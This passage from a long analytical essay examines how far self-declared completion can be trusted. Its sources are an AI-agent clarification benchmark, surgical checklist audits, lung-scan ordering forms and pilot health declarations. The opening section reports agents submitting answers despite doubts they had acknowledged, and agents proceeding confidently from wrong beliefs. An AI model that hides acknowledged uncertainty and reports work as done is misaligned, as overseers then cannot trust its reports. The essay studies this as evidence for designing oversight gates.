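| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

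Part of the drop follows from the design, because the agent had to resolve every gap to solve a task, so a mostly complete list of unknowns could still lead to a wrong result. A typical task had four gaps, and an agent with a 61.2% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, would find all four only 14% of the time.

Trinh and colleagues also penalised needless questions. Their score combines the share of gaps found (recall) with the share of questions that addressed a gap (precision):

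Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that found four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, four of them relevant, would score 14.5%. Claude got the best score in the tests, 57.5% on database tasks. On software tasks it scored 29.9%, the lowest of the four models, because only about a quarter of its questions were relevant.

Every task in the benchmark contained gaps, so the results don't show how often these agents would raise doubts about a complete request. The results do limit how strongly an agent's silence could count as evidence that nothing is missing. On database tasks, the formula for completeness flags gives silence on a particular point a likelihood ratio of at most 2.6 for Claude and 1.2 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

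When the agent was asked mattered even more. When Claude had only the task description and could not explore the database, the share of gaps it found fell from 61% to 11%, which would cut the ratio to 1.1. Many gaps became visible only after the agent had opened the tables and seen, for example, several columns that could all be the "overall rating". An agent filling in a form before starting work would miss most of these gaps, however honest it was. A gate would work better if it let the agent stop and ask questions partway through, or if it asked the agent for unknowns again before the result takes effect.

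The logs also showed agents ignoring doubts they had noticed. Trinh and colleagues sorted the failures into problems with tools, logic and alignment. In 45% of Claude's alignment failures, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. The GPT models more often proceeded confidently from a wrong belief. A rule requiring agents to ask a question when they acknowledge a doubt could help with Claude's failures, but it would do little for an agent that has no doubts.

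Newer models have replaced all four, and training can improve this skill. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, by rewarding it 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap and penalizing it 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. It earned a further reward at the end for the share of gaps it had found. The trained model found more gaps, asked more relevant questions and solved more tasks it had not seen before. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, so the model had learned more than a list of questions for one field.

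### Reviewers who feel sure

A gate can also require a reviewer to state doubts after the agent has finished. Yang and Wang gave a second model the brief and three drawings of the specification and asked it to list any mismatches. With GPT-6.1-Sol, the reviewer had no errors to find, because free questioning had already removed them. With Claude, the review led to the correction of one of four errors, the one in the gearbox bracket. Two of the remaining three were the unit errors, which a drawing of the part cannot show, so a reviewer's report of no mismatches does not rule out such errors.

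Human reviewers of agents' work can be confident and wrong. Of 43 failed tasks with a silent defect (one that gives no outward sign), 34 (79%) had a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. A gate that accepted work with those ratings would have passed all 34. Even if all sound work also received a 4 or 5, a high rating would be only about 1.3 times (43 ÷ 34) as likely for sound work as for work with a silent defect.

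The time spent was more informative than the rating. Software can record time without asking anyone, so time is harder to misstate than a number on a scale. It would probably become less informative if a gate required a minimum time, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

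## The surgical safety checklist as recorded and as performed

Surgery also has a kind of "done" report. Ticks in a patient's record are meant to show that the team stopped at set moments during the operation and confirmed certain facts aloud. Researchers have compared these ticks with what teams actually said and did.

The ticks belong to the Surgical Safety Checklist, which the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced in 2008. It has three pauses:

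- **Sign-in**, before the anaesthetic. Staff confirm the patient's identity, the procedure and the site, and ask about allergies and breathing risks.
- **Time-out**, before the first incision. Team members introduce themselves, confirm the patient and procedure again, and discuss problems they expect.
- **Sign-out**, before the patient leaves the theatre. The team confirms the count of needles, instruments and sponges, the specimen labels and the plan for recovery.

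Hospitals adapt the checklist's items to their own practice. Healthy Debate (2015), a Canadian publication, explains that the checklist exists because a complex procedure should not depend on one person's memory, and that ticking boxes is not the goal.

Each pause is meant to hold up the operation, so the surgeon should not cut until the team has confirmed the items. Managers can't attend every operation, so they need other evidence that the pauses happen. The checklist became mandatory in England and Wales in 2009. Ontario required it in the same year and introduced public reporting of compliance in 2010. St. Joseph's Health Care London's *Surgical Safety Checklist Compliance* gives one Ontario hospital's formula, which divides the number of operations where the team performed all three phases by the total number of operations. If a hospital takes the first number from its forms, it is counting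 operations where all three phases were ticked, whether or not the team performed them.

### Records compared with observation

*Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!* (Brown, Bermingham and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest gap between recorded and observed compliance. At their hospital, an audit of patient notes showed 100% compliance, while observers in the theatre found 3.5%.

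A figure that low can occur even when teams complete most items. If teams complete each item on a 20-item checklist 85% of the time, and omissions are independent, an observer who counts only perfect checklists will pass about 4% of them. Studies that count individual items find smaller but still large gaps. For *Use of surgical safety checklists in Australian operating theatres* (2017), Giles, Munn and colleagues sent trained observers into 11 hospitals and also audited medical records. Teams confirmed the patient in 99% of cases and the procedure in 97%, but the observers noted a correct instrument count in only 56%.

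Other researchers used recordings. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared video of 45 gynaecological operations in a Copenhagen theatre with their electronic records. *Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison for the time-out in 212 vascular procedures. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes a US hospital that used audio recordings to count how often teams carried out the checklist precisely.

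| Study | What it measured | Recorded or reported | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Compliance at one hospital | 100% | 3.5% |
| Giles and colleagues | Items completed, 11 hospitals | 86% | 27% |
| Møller and colleagues | Items completed, all three pauses | 89% | 47% |
| Rennie and colleagues | Items completed, time-out only | 95.5% | 46.8% |
| Patient Safety Solutions | Compliance at a US hospital, by audio | 97.6% | 73.6% |

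The standards differ between rows, so the hospitals can't be ranked, but in every row the record is more favourable than the observation. In nine Spanish hospitals, where researchers observed 85 operations, agreement between the record and the observation was little better than chance on every item (kappa below 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

*Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) covers 294 operations in five UK hospitals, whose audit data generally showed high compliance. Teams attempted a time-out in 257 operations (87.4%) and a sign-out in only 26 (8.8%). They communicated all the required information in 141 time-outs (48% of all operations). Individual hospitals attempted a time-out in 42% to 100% of operations, but the rate did not differ significantly between surgical specialties, so the hospital seems to matter more than the type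 of surgery.

Both video studies used the OR Black Box, a recording system whose maker profits if hospitals distrust their written records. The in-person observers had no such commercial interest and found gaps at least as large. People tend to follow a checklist more carefully when they know someone is watching, so performance on an ordinary day may be worse than these figures suggest.

### What a tick is worth

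If staff tick a box in every case, whether or not the team did the check, the tick has a likelihood ratio of 1. At Brown and colleagues' hospital, the odds that a team had complied were about 1 to 28, and an auditor's reading of the notes did not change them.

The ratio would also be 1 at a hospital where teams complied 99% of the time and ticked every box. Nearly all the ticks would be true, but an auditor could not tell this hospital from the other one by reading their notes.

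Staff in Copenhagen did not tick every box every time, so a tick could have been some evidence that the team had performed the item. Møller and colleagues published how often the team said each item aloud at the right pause, how often the nurse ticked it, and how often the two agreed. These figures are enough to calculate a likelihood ratio for individual items.

| Item | Ticked when the team said it | Ticked when the team did not | Likelihood ratio |
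|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure (sign-in) | 27 of 27 | 18 of 18 | 1.00 |
| Surgical site (time-out) | 34 of 34 | 11 of 11 | 1.00 |
| Known allergies | 34 of 37 | 6 of 8 | 1.23 |
| Whether antibiotics are needed | 3 of 5 | 28 of 40 | 0.86 |
| Surgeon's expected problems | 29 of 31 | 12 of 14 | 1.09 |
| Anaesthetist's expected problems | 9 of 10 | 31 of 35 | 1.02 |
| Team introductions | 3 of 3 | 40 of 42 | 1.05 |

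Some of these counts are very small, so the differences between the ratios mean little, but all the ratios are close to 1. A tick beside "team introductions", for example, was almost as likely when nobody had introduced themselves during the time-out as when team members had.

The ticks also followed a pattern that had little to do with what people said. In 31 of the operations, the nurse always ticked the same 12 of the 15 sign-in items. In the other 14, the nurse never ticked five of those 12, including the items on blood loss and antibiotics. This looks more like two habits of filling in the form than two kinds of operation, although Møller and colleagues did not test that explanation.

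The researchers treated an item as done only if somebody said it aloud at the correct pause. Staff had checked the anaesthetic machine and the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, but rarely said so. They had also counted the sponges and instruments aloud in every operation, but usually too early to be part of the sign-out. A nurse who ticked these items may have meant only that someone had done the work. If so, many of the ticks were true, and the 47% understates how much checking took place.

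This defence has limits, because an early count can miss a sponge that is lost later, and people can't introduce themselves silently. The record also shows 42 sign-outs, while the video shows 36. At least six of the nine operations without a sign-out were therefore recorded as having one, so the likelihood ratio for a recorded sign-out is at most 1.5.

### How false ticks come about

In Copenhagen, the circulating nurse, who works outside the sterile area, ticks every item for the whole team. Surgeons led 43 of the 45 time-outs, so the nurse was declaring what other people had said, often while busy with other tasks. The record does not show when a pause took place, so an auditor can't distinguish ticks made during the conversation from ticks made before or after it.

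Electronic forms may widen the gap between the checklist as recorded and as performed. In the Spanish hospitals, an electronic format was associated with higher recorded compliance and lower actual compliance. Filling in a screen takes so little effort that staff can do it separately from the conversation it is supposed to document.

The people who should take part are often missing. Gynaecologists joined the sign-in for only two of the 45 Copenhagen operations. Tully, Ng and colleagues point out in *Improving the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist sign-out* that a senior surgeon may leave a junior colleague to close the wound at the end of an operation. In Rennie and colleagues' study, more experienced surgeons were less likely to start the time-out and less likely to complete it thoroughly.

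Staff who are present may be too busy to take part. Tully and colleagues measured staff workload at the end of seven operations in Oxford, during the 28 minutes around each of three events. The whole team was free to talk for 3 of the 28 minutes around the final nursing count, 10 around the closing of the wound, and 2 around the patient's transfer to a trolley. A badly timed sign-out therefore competes with urgent work for the team's attention. In Copenhagen, half of the time-outs took about 42 seconds or less, though each had eight items to cover.

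The Oxford hospitals' own audit in 2018 reported 90% to 100% compliance, in contrast with what had been observed by Tully and colleagues, who suggest that the "tick-box culture" may persist because hospitals face disciplinary and financial consequences for missing the standard. If so, a hospital risks penalties when staff honestly leave a box blank, but can avoid them with a false tick unless somebody is watching. *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues, 2014) reports interviews with 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists, which found that staff often documented the checklist as complete when it was not.

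When a nurse ticks items the team skipped, it usually resembles rubber-stamping more than deliberate deceit. The nurse has a form to finish, the operation is going well, and on most days the skipped items would have made no difference.

### Redesigning the pauses

To change how teams used the checklist, Brown and colleagues replaced the paper version with a reusable laminated one, ran an education campaign, coached staff and revised the process in response to feedback. Over five audits, observed compliance rose from 3.5% to 63%. Auditing the notes could not have detected this improvement, because the compliance recorded in them was already 100% at the start.

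The project had no comparison group and made several changes at once, so it can't show which part worked. The observation itself may have helped. More than a third of checklists still fell short at the end.

*Writing's on the wall* (Cushley, Knight and colleagues, 2021) describes a different problem at Gloucestershire Royal Hospital. Observers found that teams covered 91% of the time-out items, but only 58% of the staff present stopped what they were doing and listened. All 110 staff surveyed agreed that the checklist was done before every operation, but only 23% agreed that the whole team gave it their full attention, and 52% said the person reading out the questions often answered them too.

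Even when teams did discuss a task, they did not always carry it out. They discussed antibiotics in 99% of time-outs but gave them before the incision in only 62% of cases. They discussed keeping the patient warm in every time-out but had started warming in only 48% of cases. Teams often held the time-out soon after the patient arrived, before these tasks were done, and then forgot some of them. Knowing that a team had discussed antibiotics was therefore almost no help in judging whether the patient had received them in time.

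The hospital put a poster-sized checklist on the wall, shortened the items and moved the time-out to just before the incision. In the second re-audit, teams covered 99% of sign-in items and all the time-out items, everyone paid attention, and every patient who needed antibiotics had them before the incision. These results come from only 23 operations, all in orthopaedic theatres, whereas the first audit covered several specialties. The staff also knew about the audits. In the first re-audit, which covered 18 general surgery operations, teams still gave antibiotics in time in only 67% of cases.

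New Zealand hospitals also use wall charts. According to the Health Quality & Safety Commission, a government body, putting the list on the wall lets everyone see what is coming and use it to guide discussion. Mercy Hospital's *Surgical Safety Checklist Procedure* has a different profession lead each pause, which makes it harder for one person to ask and answer all the questions while the others carry on working. *A prospective, observational study of the effects of implementation strategy* compared 100 operations at each of two New Zealand hospitals and found better engagement where staff shared leadership of the checklist.

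Of these redesigns, only the one by Tully and colleagues had a comparison group. Based on the workload measurements, they moved the sign-out to just after the wound was closed, before staff removed the surgical drapes. The circulating nurse addressed the surgeon directly, and the surgeon repeated the information back. A further check took place in the recovery room. The vascular surgery department used the new version, while orthopaedics kept the standard one.

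| Sign-outs with | Vascular, before | Vascular, after | Orthopaedics, before | Orthopaedics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every item completed | 23 of 34 (68%) | 29 of 34 (85%) | 48 of 76 (63%) | 30 of 41 (73%) |
| The whole team present | 28 of 34 (82%) | 34 of 34 (100%) | 55 of 76 (72%) | 33 of 41 (80%) |
| Active participation | 21 of 34 (62%) | 31 of 34 (91%) | 53 of 76 (70%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |

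In orthopaedics, teams completed the whole checklist more often but participated less, so an audit that counted completed checklists would have recorded progress. In the vascular department, the rise in participation was probably not due to chance (p = 0.010), but the rise in completion could have been (p = 0.22). These figures are approximate because some observers dropped out during the first phase, and the observers agreed less about participation than about the other two measures.

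### Errors planted in the time-out

A time-out can miss mistakes even when everyone is present and the team reads every item aloud. In Muensterer (2021), *Timeout procedure in paediatric surgery*, two senior surgeons secretly introduced errors at random into the time-out before planned operations on children, to see whether anyone would object. Nobody objected in almost half of the cases.

An observer with a form would have scored many of these time-outs as complete, because the team had read out the items. A team might be less alert to a slip by a senior surgeon than to one by a junior colleague, so the detection rate could differ with another speaker. The experiment still measures whether a wrong answer would stop the operation, which neither the record nor ordinary observation can do.

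### The dispute over deaths and complications

The checklist spread quickly because of a study of eight hospitals in low-, middle- and high-income countries, completed in 2009. After the hospitals introduced it, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients and complications from 11% to 7%. The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements during that period may have contributed. Lifebox's *Checking In On The Checklist* reports that, a decade after the checklist's launch, facilities in 70% of the world's countries said they used it.

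In 2014, a much larger study in Ontario found no such benefit. According to Møller and colleagues, David Urbach and colleagues compared results at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each introduced the checklist. The hospitals reported using it 98% of the time, but complications and deaths did not fall significantly.

Critics objected that the 98% compliance figure was self-reported, that most of the hospitals had used the WHO version without adapting it, that staff had received written material but no formal training, and that three months was a short time. The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that ticking the boxes is not enough, because the checklist depends on how people behave and on the culture of the operating theatre. On this view, the benefit comes from the conversation the checklist prompts, and Ontario had mostly measured whether the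 form was filled in.

Comparisons of records with observation strongly support the first objection. Hospitals elsewhere recorded 86% or 89% of items as done when observers found 27% or 47%. Suppose the checklist cuts complications by 36%, as in the eight hospitals, but only where teams carry it out, and a quarter of teams do. The overall reduction would be 9%, which is much harder to detect. Urbach also co-authored the interview study in which staff described checklists being falsely documented as complete.

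But defenders of the checklist can use this argument to dismiss any disappointing result, by saying that the teams performed it badly. Only a study that observes the pauses and also follows the patients can test the argument. Møller and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of theatre recordings in which better performance of the checklist was associated with better outcomes. That supports Leape's view, although teams that communicate well during the checklist probably also communicate well during the rest of the operation, which could explain the better outcomes. Møller and colleagues' own data are too few to test Leape's view. The eight patients who returned to hospital within 30 days had sign-ins about as complete as those in the whole sample (43% of items against 40%) and slightly less complete sign-outs (49% against 57%).

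Later research tends to show a benefit. Møller and colleagues cite several studies that found fewer deaths or complications, including a 2018 meta-analysis, and Tully and colleagues cite a 2019 Scottish study that linked the checklist to lower surgical mortality. In Ontario, however, outcomes of children's surgery showed no large improvement after the checklist became mandatory.

These findings are compatible if the checklist helps when teams use it properly but a mandate does not reliably make them do so. Hospital managers can order staff to fill in a form, and in Ontario almost all hospitals reported using the checklist within months. Getting a surgeon, an anaesthetist and a nurse to stop work and listen to each other took coaching, a better-timed pause and an observer in the room to check whether they did.

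## Laboratory results typed in to order a lung scan

Checking a tick on a surgical checklist takes an observer or a recording, because the conversation behind it usually leaves no other trace. A typed laboratory result is much easier to check. Emergency doctors at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston who ordered a particular lung scan had to enter a blood test result that the laboratory already had on file. Researchers compared the entries with the laboratory's records and found that most were correct.

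The scan, called CT pulmonary angiography, is used to find pulmonary embolisms, which are blood clots lodged in the arteries of the lungs. Embolisms cause about 100,000 deaths a year in the United States, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. The symptoms, such as chest pain and breathlessness, have many other causes, and doctors who fear missing a case investigate many people who do not have one. *Usability Testing of a Complex Clinical Decision Support Tool* reports that 80% to 90% of investigations find no embolism. The scan is fast and accurate, but it exposes patients to radiation and requires a dye that can harm the kidneys.

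### A blood test, a score and an alert

D-dimer is a fragment that enters the blood when the body breaks down a clot. A normal level is good evidence against an embolism, but a high level is weak evidence of one, because D-dimer also rises after surgery and during infection or pregnancy. *Computed tomographic pulmonary angiography and pulmonary embolism* examined 14 months of scans at a Scottish hospital. The original reports described embolisms in some patients with low D-dimer levels, but a specialist panel reread the scans and found those reports wrong.

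Before relying on the blood test, doctors estimate the patient's risk, often with the Wells score, which runs from 0 to 12.5.

| Wells item | Points |
|---|---|
| Signs of a clot in a leg vein | 3 |
| Embolism is the likeliest diagnosis, or as likely as any other | 3 |
| Heart rate above 100 | 1.5 |
| Recent surgery or several days of immobility | 1.5 |
| An earlier clot in a leg or lung | 1.5 |
| Coughing up blood | 1 |
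| Cancer | 1 |

Ridley's *Study finds docs aren't 'gaming' decision-support software* describes how the Boston form used these entries. The doctor filled in the Wells items and the D-dimer result, and the software calculated the score. An order with a score above 4 went through. For a score of 4 or less, the software checked the typed D-dimer result. "Elevated" let the order proceed, while "normal" brought up an alert advising against the scan. If there was no result, the software displayed advice to order the test or wait for it. Doctors could override this advice and order the scan.

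### 1,296 orders compared with the laboratory

In *Examining clinical decision support integrity*, Gupta and Raja (2014) checked the D-dimer entries for all 1,296 patients whose doctors ordered the scan in 2011 for a suspected embolism.

| D-dimer entry | Orders | Share of all orders |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,175 | 90.7% |
| Wrong, with no effect on the alerts | 66 | 5.1% |
| Wrong, "elevated" when the result was normal | 15 | 1.2% |
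| Wrong, "not ordered" when the result was normal | 40 | 3.1% |

The last two rows contain the 55 errors that spared the doctor an alert. They make up 4.2% of all orders and 45% of the 121 errors. Ridley's article at one point gives 4.2% as the share of errors that could be gaming, which understates that share about tenfold.

How strongly a typed "elevated" indicated a truly elevated result depends on how many low-risk patients had a normal result. If there were 300, doctors wrongly typed "elevated" for 5% of them. Assuming they entered elevated results correctly about 91% of the time, which was the overall rate, the likelihood ratio would be about 18. In the worst case, the 55 misreported patients were the only ones with normal results, and the ratio would still be about 3.3. Both ratios are well above those for the ticks in the Copenhagen operating theatre, which were all close to 1.

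### What the direction of the errors shows

If doctors were gaming the form, their errors should mostly have helped them get the scan. In fact 45% did, and honest slips could produce a similar figure. When a low-risk patient's result is normal, both of the wrong answers in the table avoid the alert against scanning, so even an accidental error helps the doctor get the scan. In an invented example, 400 of 1,000 low-risk patients have normal results and 600 have elevated ones, and doctors accidentally misreport 10% of each group. They make 100 errors, and the 40 involving normal results spare them an alert.

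Comparing error rates between high-risk and low-risk patients would reveal more about why doctors misreport D-dimer results than counting errors would. High-risk patients could serve as a control group because their orders go through regardless of the D-dimer result entered, so doctors gain nothing by misstating it. If doctors misreported normal results much more often for low-risk patients, convenience would be a likely reason. Carelessness would be a better explanation if the rates were similar.

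The 15 false "elevated" entries are the hardest to explain as honest mistakes, because the laboratory had returned a normal result before the doctor placed the order. A busy doctor could still have misremembered the result or picked the wrong option, though. The 40 "not ordered" entries could more easily have been made in ignorance, because a colleague may have requested the test. Doctors also had less to gain from entering "not ordered", since, according to Ridley, the software responded to a missing result with advice.

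Doctors later cancelled 21 of the 55 orders, which they would be unlikely to do if they had lied to get the scan. The other 34 patients had the scan, and none had an embolism. Gupta and Raja did not assess motive and concluded only that a small proportion of entries "may be intentionally erroneous".

Deliberate false entries do happen in hospitals. In *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, a physician describes a repeated pop-up that blocked prescribing until the doctor entered new data, and says "you are just going to make it up". A nurse in the same study emptied a catheter bag at 11 pm but recorded the time as 9.59 pm, because the system closed each day's record at 10 pm and left no way to enter the true time. The Boston form did not force doctors to give a false answer in this way, since they could type "normal" and still order the scan.

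### Why most entries were right

The doctor entered one laboratory result for one patient, and that result did not depend on the doctor's opinion. A doctor deciding on this scan would usually have seen the result already or could find it quickly. The order also identified the doctor who placed it, and anyone with access to the laboratory system could later show that an entry was false. A completeness flag like the one in the deletion example has few of these advantages.

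The option to override probably also helped, because doctors who answered honestly could still order the scan. Gupta and Raja did not compare different forms, so their results cannot show which of these features mattered most. Doctors still made mistakes even though the question was specific and checkable. In 78 of the 121 errors, the laboratory result was already available when the doctor made the entry. Gupta and Raja suggest that accuracy of about 90% to 95% may be an inherent limit when clinicians type in data.

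### Retyping a value the hospital already held

Doctors ordered scans through a separate web-based system that did not fill in the D-dimer field from the patient's record. The researchers recommended connecting the system to the record so that software could enter the value, an approach other gates also use. This would have prevented the 15 false "elevated" entries. It would also have exposed any "not ordered" entry made after the laboratory had returned a result, but it could not have supplied pending results.

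Having doctors write the value themselves may make them consider it before requesting a scan, a benefit that automatic entry could lose. *Mandatory adherence to diagnostic protocol increases the yield of CTPA* describes a hospital that required doctors to write the Wells score and any available D-dimer result on the request form. Of the 249 patients scanned under this rule, 29.6% had an embolism, compared with 23.0% in an earlier group from 2011. But the study compared two periods, so other changes between them may explain the difference.

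Even under this rule, seven patients had the scan despite a low Wells score and a low D-dimer. Their doctors had recorded this evidence against scanning but still requested the scan. None of the seven had an embolism.

### The three-point judgement

A laboratory can confirm a D-dimer result and a monitor can confirm a heart rate, but no record can confirm a doctor's answer to the Wells item on whether embolism is the most likely diagnosis. That answer depends on how likely the doctor thought an embolism was compared with pneumonia or a strained muscle. A negative scan does not prove the answer false, because the most likely diagnosis can turn out to be wrong.

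This item alone can decide whether the scan goes ahead. A patient whose only other sign is a fast heart rate scores 1.5, so the software checks the D-dimer result. If the doctor also considers embolism the most likely diagnosis, the score rises to 4.5 and the scan goes ahead regardless of the D-dimer result. The item has the same effect for any patient who scores between 1.5 and 4 points on the other items.

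This limits how much gaming the D-dimer comparison can detect. A doctor who wanted a scan for such a patient did not need to misstate a laboratory result. Declaring embolism the most likely diagnosis would have been enough, and Gupta and Raja's comparison would not have counted that as an error. The 4.2% is therefore an upper limit on gaming through misstated D-dimer results, not on all gaming of the form.

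AuntMinnie's *Why are doctors overriding CT guidelines for PE patients?* reports a study in which Soterios Gyftopoulos and colleagues at New York University reviewed the cases of 208 patients who had the scan in early 2016. When they assumed that embolism was a likely diagnosis in every patient, 25% of the scans went against the guidelines. Without that assumption, 37.3% did, so how the researchers treated this one item determined whether about one scan in eight counted as justified.

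Only 8.5% of the scans found an embolism. The doctors may still have been right to suspect one, since a diagnosis with a 15% chance can be the most likely if every alternative is less probable. But the low rate suggests that doctors can answer "yes" to this item when the risk is fairly low. *Usability Testing of a Complex Clinical Decision Support Tool* says that doctors often overestimate the risk of embolism because it is serious and hard to diagnose. A doctor who does this may sincerely give the three points, so inflated scores need not be dishonest.

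A doctor's suspicion may also reflect facts that the score leaves out. About 43% of the potentially avoidable scans in New York were of patients with at least one risk factor missing from the guidelines, such as pregnancy or chronic kidney disease. *Comparing 'clinical hunch' against clinical decision support systems* found embolisms in 15% of scans ordered on a hunch, with no D-dimer test and no mention of a scoring rule in the record. The rate was 19% when doctors followed the Wells procedure and 11% when they bypassed a step. The researchers calculated the scores afterwards from the patients' records, which may not include the doctor's original judgement.

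A hospital could still check whether the item is useful across a group of patients. If embolisms were no more common among patients whose doctors answered "yes" than among similar patients whose doctors answered "no", the answer would not be improving the score. The comparison would need results for the patients who were not scanned, and it could not show whether any individual answer was sincere.

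### When doctors overrode the alert

Medical Xpress' *Adherence to clinical decision support ups odds of acute PE ID* (2017) covers a larger study by Zihao Yan, of the same Boston hospital, and colleagues. They examined 2,993 scans of 2,655 patients between January 2011 and August 2013. According to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging, a scan counted as an override if the patient had a Wells score of 4 or less and either a normal D-dimer result or no result.

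| | Scans | Embolisms found | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor followed the advice | 2,404 | 270 | 11.2% |
| Doctor overrode the advice | 589 | 25 | 4.2% |

Doctors overrode the advice in 19.7% of scans. The unadjusted odds of finding an embolism were 65% lower after an override. Some of that difference is expected because every patient in the override group had a low Wells score. Radiology Business' *When providers follow CDS guidelines, the odds of an acute PE finding* reports that the odds were still about 51% lower after Yan and colleagues adjusted for differences in risk factors.

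All 25 embolisms in the override group were among the 563 patients without a D-dimer test, and none were among the 26 with a normal result. Refusing every override could therefore have delayed some important diagnoses, whereas requiring the missing blood test would probably have led to a scan for most of those patients.

Overrides averaged about 18 a month, compared with fewer than five D-dimer errors a month that avoided an alert in 2011. Doctors who disagreed with the software seem to have ignored its advice openly much more often than they avoided it by entering a false result. The two studies' counts do not fully agree, however, since Gupta and Raja found 34 scans after misreported normal results in 2011 alone, while Yan and colleagues counted 26 scans after normal results in 32 months. Yan's group may have relied on what doctors typed, which would put the misreported results in other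 categories.

The study covered only patients who had the scan, so it cannot show how many scans the alerts prevented. A later study of hospital inpatients suggests that such advice may have little overall effect. Radiology Business' *Clinical decision support significantly reduces use of CT for pulmonary embolism* reports that Amita Sharma and colleagues examined a system that let an order proceed if the patient had a positive D-dimer from the past two days. The share of scans that found an embolism did not change significantly (15.2% before the system and 16.5% after), but AuntMinnie's *Clinical decision support boosts PE diagnostic yield on CTPA* reports a higher share when doctors followed the recommendations.

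Doctors often overrode the system, and the researchers identified only four cancelled scans. None of the 60 scans done after a negative D-dimer found an embolism. Doctors may also dismiss such a tool before it gives any advice. *Automated Pulmonary Embolism Risk Assessment Using the Wells Criteria* reports that doctors at one institution dismissed a Wells tool in 65% of cases, even though the share of positive scans was 38% higher among those who used it.

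### The Medicare imaging rule

In 2014 the US Congress authorised a rule that would have made this kind of consultation a condition of payment across Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, which is run by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). As CMS's *Appropriate Use Criteria Program* describes it, a practitioner ordering a CT, MRI or similar advanced scan for a Medicare outpatient or emergency patient would have to consult approved software. The software would show whether the order met the criteria for appropriate use, or whether no criteria applied, and the claim for payment would include information about the consultation.

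The rule required doctors to consult the software but not to follow its advice. CMS planned to deny claims that lacked the proper consultation information. Doctors with unusual ordering patterns would eventually have needed approval before ordering scans, but CMS had not published a method for identifying them.

CMS never enforced the rule. Voluntary reporting began in July 2018, and a testing period without penalties followed in January 2020. After several delays, CMS paused the programme and rescinded its regulations, effective 1 January 2024. It also told providers to stop putting consultation information on claims and has set no date for resuming the programme.

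On its programme page, the agency says only that the pause is for re-evaluation. According to The Hertel Report, the American College of Radiology, which supported the rule, pointed to CMS's difficulty processing claims in real time and the risk of wrongly denying them. TechTarget, a technology publisher, attributes the decision to years of trouble fitting the criteria into existing systems. The law firm Reed Smith (2025) adds that the penalties would have fallen mainly on imaging centres, although the ordering doctors were responsible for the consultation. A centre could have lost its payment because the ordering doctor omitted information or entered it wrongly.

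Supporters have proposed a different enforcement method in the Radiology Outpatient Ordering Transmission (ROOT) Act. According to Reed Smith, it would drop the real-time claims checks. Doctors would instead attest that they had consulted the criteria when they ordered the scan, and auditors would review orders afterwards. Imaging Technology News (2026) reported in July that a broader House bill on Medicare payment included the proposal. If the software kept a log of consultations, an auditor could test the attestation against it, but would still need the patient's record to check what the doctor had entered.

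## Health declarations by pilots

A US pilot who admits to an illness may have to stop flying, which can end a professional's career. Doctors at the Boston hospital could admit that a D-dimer result was normal and still order the scan, and honesty in the invented deletion example led to only a two-day delay. Pilots also usually know the true answer, because the questions concern their own illnesses, medicines and visits to doctors, so ignorance is less likely to explain their false declarations than those of the chatbot users.

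### From the form to the decision

Most US pilots need a medical certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2008), a report by the office that audits the government for Congress, describes the process:

1. The pilot fills in an application that includes a medical history, certifies that it is complete and true, and allows the FAA to look up their driving record.
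2. A medical examiner, usually a doctor in private practice, reads the history and examines the pilot.
3. The examiner issues the certificate, refuses it, or leaves the decision to the FAA.
4. The FAA's computer system picks out some applications for staff to review. The FAA also checks a national register of drivers for offences involving drink or drugs.

The medical examination covers blood pressure, pulse, vision, hearing and urine, none of which would normally reveal depression or a past seizure. Scovel (2007) told Congress in *Falsification of FAA Airman Medical Certificate Applications by Disability Recipients* that the examiner depends heavily on the history the pilot provides. He was then inspector general of the Department of Transportation, which oversees the FAA.

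Answering "yes" does not always ground a pilot. Pilots with controlled high blood pressure can usually keep their certificates. For some more serious conditions, the FAA can grant a "special issuance", a certificate for a pilot who does not meet a medical standard but can show they are safe to fly. Getting one can take a long time. *Breaking the Pilot Healthcare Barrier* (Hoffman, Bjerke and Tvaryanas, 2022) says that a pilot who reports a new condition may lose the certificate temporarily or permanently, and often has to pay for an expensive evaluation. Even a change in the dose of an antidepressant can ground a pilot for three months, according to a Reuters report published by KSL, *Senate approves mental health legislation for pilots, air traffic controllers*.

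The FAA rarely refuses applicants outright. In 2006 it received 439,390 applications and denied 5,947. Of those denials, 91% went to applicants who had not sent further information or taken some other step the FAA required. But these figures do not show the months other pilots spent waiting, or how many applicants avoided a refusal by leaving something out.

The FAA's quality checks were poorly suited to finding omissions. In 2007 its reviewers randomly sampled 500 certificates from 189,239 applications that showed no potentially disqualifying condition, and found none wrongly issued. Among 500 applications that did show such a condition, they found 19 wrongly issued certificates. The reviewers worked mainly from the applications and examination results, so they would have counted a certificate as correctly issued if the pilot had successfully hidden an illness.

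### Disability records in northern California

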